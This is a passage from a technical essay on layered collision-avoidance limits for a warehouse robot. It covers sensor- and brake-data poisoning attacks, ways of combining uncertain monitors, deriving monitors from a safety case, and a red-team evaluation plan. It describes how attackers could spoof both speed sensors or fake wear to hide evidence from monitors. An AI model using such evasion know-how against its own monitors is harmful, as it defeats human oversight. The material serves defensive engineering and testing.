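Because the rule can only tighten the limit, poisoning can't push it below the formula's value, but it can stop the limit from rising when it should. An attacker who makes worn brakes look new keeps *E* at 0, which leads to the same collision at 1.2 metres per second. The quarterly brake measurements and 12-centimetre margin from the earlier example would cover hidden wear that builds up at the normal rate, provided that the engineers take the measurements with the separate instrument.

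The layers make it easier for an attacker to force the robot to stop. One false high speed reading lengthens the limit to 4 metres, and one faked weak stop limits the robot to a third of its top speed until a person arrives. Faking gradual wear for 15 weeks raises *E* to its maximum. If harmless objects turn up evenly along the robot's path, the robot then makes 19% more needless stops at full speed until someone measures the brakes. The upper bound on *E* keeps this increase from growing further.

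Halasz and Buhnova warn in *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems* that, in a fleet, one machine's safety reaction can look like a threat to another, whose reaction sets off the next. The whole group could stall permanently, especially if someone designed one machine to cause it. The warehouse robots should therefore respond to measured distances rather than to reports that a neighbour has braked.

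### Combining uncertain monitors

The robot also needs to check whether its assumptions still hold. One monitor might report 95% confidence in the brakes and another only 30% confidence in the speed reading. Multiplying the two gives 28.5%, which reflects the robot's need for both, whereas averaging gives 62.5% and obscures the low confidence in the speed reading.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, compared several ways of combining two monitors. They proved that a system was safe under stated assumptions, then used the monitors to estimate the chance that each assumption held. They tested this on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The table shows how far the stated confidence differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes, in percentage points. Overconfidence is the largest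 amount by which stated confidence exceeded that frequency in any range of confidence.

| Method | Average error, car | Average error, underwater | Overconfidence, car | Overconfidence, underwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 29 | 11 | 46 | 32 |
| Second monitor alone | 24 | 24 | 44 | 32 |
| Weighted average | 22 | 19 | 47 | 42 |
| Product | 13 | 11 | 18 | 18 |
| Product, squared | 21 | 24 | 18 | None |
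| Logistic regression | 13 | 8 | None | 14 |

Logistic regression, which fits the weights to data, did best overall. But it needs examples of both monitors' outputs together with the outcome, and those examples are unlikely to include the next attack. Multiplying the monitors' outputs needs no such data and was much less overconfident than averaging them. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence in one case but increased the average error.

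The product is accurate only if the assumptions fail independently. If one cause can break both, the product is too low, which is the safer mistake. With backup sensors, assuming independence can make the figure too high, as it did for the car's two barriers in the ReSonAte example. If the robot needs only one of two speed sensors and each is right 90% of the time, the chance that at least one is right is 99% if they fail independently but 90% if they always fail together. Designers who expect an attacker should use the lower figure unless the sensors are really separate.

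The assumptions that matter can also depend on the situation. In an earlier position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues note that when the underwater vehicle detects no obstacle, a missed obstacle matters but a false detection doesn't. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the two, so such formulas should be checked.) They also advise monitoring all the assumptions about one component together, because a single blurred sonar image can break several at once.

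In the warehouse robot, low combined confidence may only slow the robot down or raise an alert. High confidence must never shorten the limit, because an attacker could then benefit from making the monitors look healthy.

### Showing that the monitors suffice

A list of monitors based on engineering judgement alone is hard to defend. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive monitors from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For each claim in the safety case, they ask what could happen in operation to prove it wrong. Each answer becomes something to monitor, with a trigger. In their self-driving car example, a review begins when the fleet misses pedestrians 10% more often per 1,000 miles than it did in testing.

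For the robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence against it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve the rate assumed in the limit | Routine stops | Braking weaker than the current estimate |
| The speed reading is correct | The two sensors disagree | A difference above 0.3 m/s |
| The tested software is running | Version number | Any unapproved version |
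| The scanner sees obstacles | A known marker in each aisle | A missed marker |

There are enough monitors if every claim has either a monitor or a written reason why it doesn't need one. When a trigger fires, a named organisation has to investigate and either document why the claim still holds or restrict the system, for example by lowering its speed.

This method finds only the challenges that people think of, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy consider faults and changes more than deliberate attacks. For each row, designers should therefore ask whether an attacker could cause the problem and hide the evidence. In the robot's table, an attacker who controls both speed sensors can hide the evidence in the first two rows.

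CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published with partner agencies in December 2025, adds two restrictions for industrial sites. Language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, and if AI updates control logic, there should be safety thresholds or alternative sensors that create points where a person can intervene. The guidance also allows software thresholds to move from set points towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. The layered design would permit anomaly detection only in addition to the set point.

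### What has been tested

| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Compute the limit from stopping distance | Proofs and use on real machines, against faults but not adaptive attackers |
| Generate safety rules from a hazard analysis | Applied to an industrial robot |
| Edit commands before resorting to a stop | A cruise-control case study with faulty commands |
| Multiply confidences | Two case studies, without attackers |
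| Update only between runs | Proof about false alarms; the benefit against attackers is inferred |
| Derive monitors from the safety case | A worked example, with evaluation left to later work |
| Let the learned layer only tighten | Proposed by Marín and Chaudhary without experiments |
| Tie the rate of change to physical wear | Inferred |
| Require two people for a relaxation | Inferred |
| Use all the layers together | Inferred |

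### An evaluation plan

The layered trigger has to outperform a well-chosen fixed one with the same number of false alarms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety monitors for AI agents, treats a learned monitor as fallible and limited by its ROC curve, which plots the share of dangers caught against the rate of false alarms. Moving the threshold only picks another point on the same curve. That result assumes a fixed set of cases, but an attacker who reacts to the monitor changes them, so testers have to design new attacks for each version of the monitor.

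Suppose the robot meets equally many harmless objects at 1 and at 3 metres per second, and needless stops rise in proportion to the limit. With *E* at 0, the formula's average limit is 2.5 metres, so a fixed limit of 2.5 metres gives the same number of needless stops. The table compares the two when the robot drives at an obstacle at full speed:

| Attack | Fixed limit of 2.5 m | Layered limit |
|---|---|---|
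| Hijacked planner only | Hits at 2.2 m/s | Stops |
| One speed sensor reports 1 m/s | Hits at 2.2 m/s | Stops |
| Both speed sensors report 1 m/s | Hits at 2.2 m/s | Hits at 3 m/s |
| Wet floor | Hits at 2.6 m/s | Hits at 2 m/s |

The layered version is better in three rows and worse in one. Whether it is the better design overall depends on how hard it is to corrupt both speed sensors. Testers should find that out by trying to corrupt them.

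A full evaluation would go as follows:

1. Build three versions: the best fixed limit, the formula alone, and the formula with the learned layer.
2. Run each without attacks and adjust them until their false-alarm rates match. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 false alarms. At one per 100 hours, that means 10,000 hours for each version, or 20 robots running continuously for three weeks.
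3. Give the attackers the design documents, a copy of the robot and the current value of *E*. Let them try repeatedly and revise their attacks against each version.
4. Continue for longer than the learned layer needs to cross its range. For this robot that is at least 15 weeks, and preferably a simulated two-year brake life that includes several relaxations.
5. Record the worst impact speed an undetected attack achieves, and separately the working hours lost to forced stops.
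6. Remove one layer at a time and repeat the attacks, to find out which layer provides the protection.

The testers should agree beforehand on what results would count against the learned layer. If removing it leaves the impact speeds unchanged and reduces the hours lost to forced stops, the robot should go into service without it and use the quarterly brake measurement instead.
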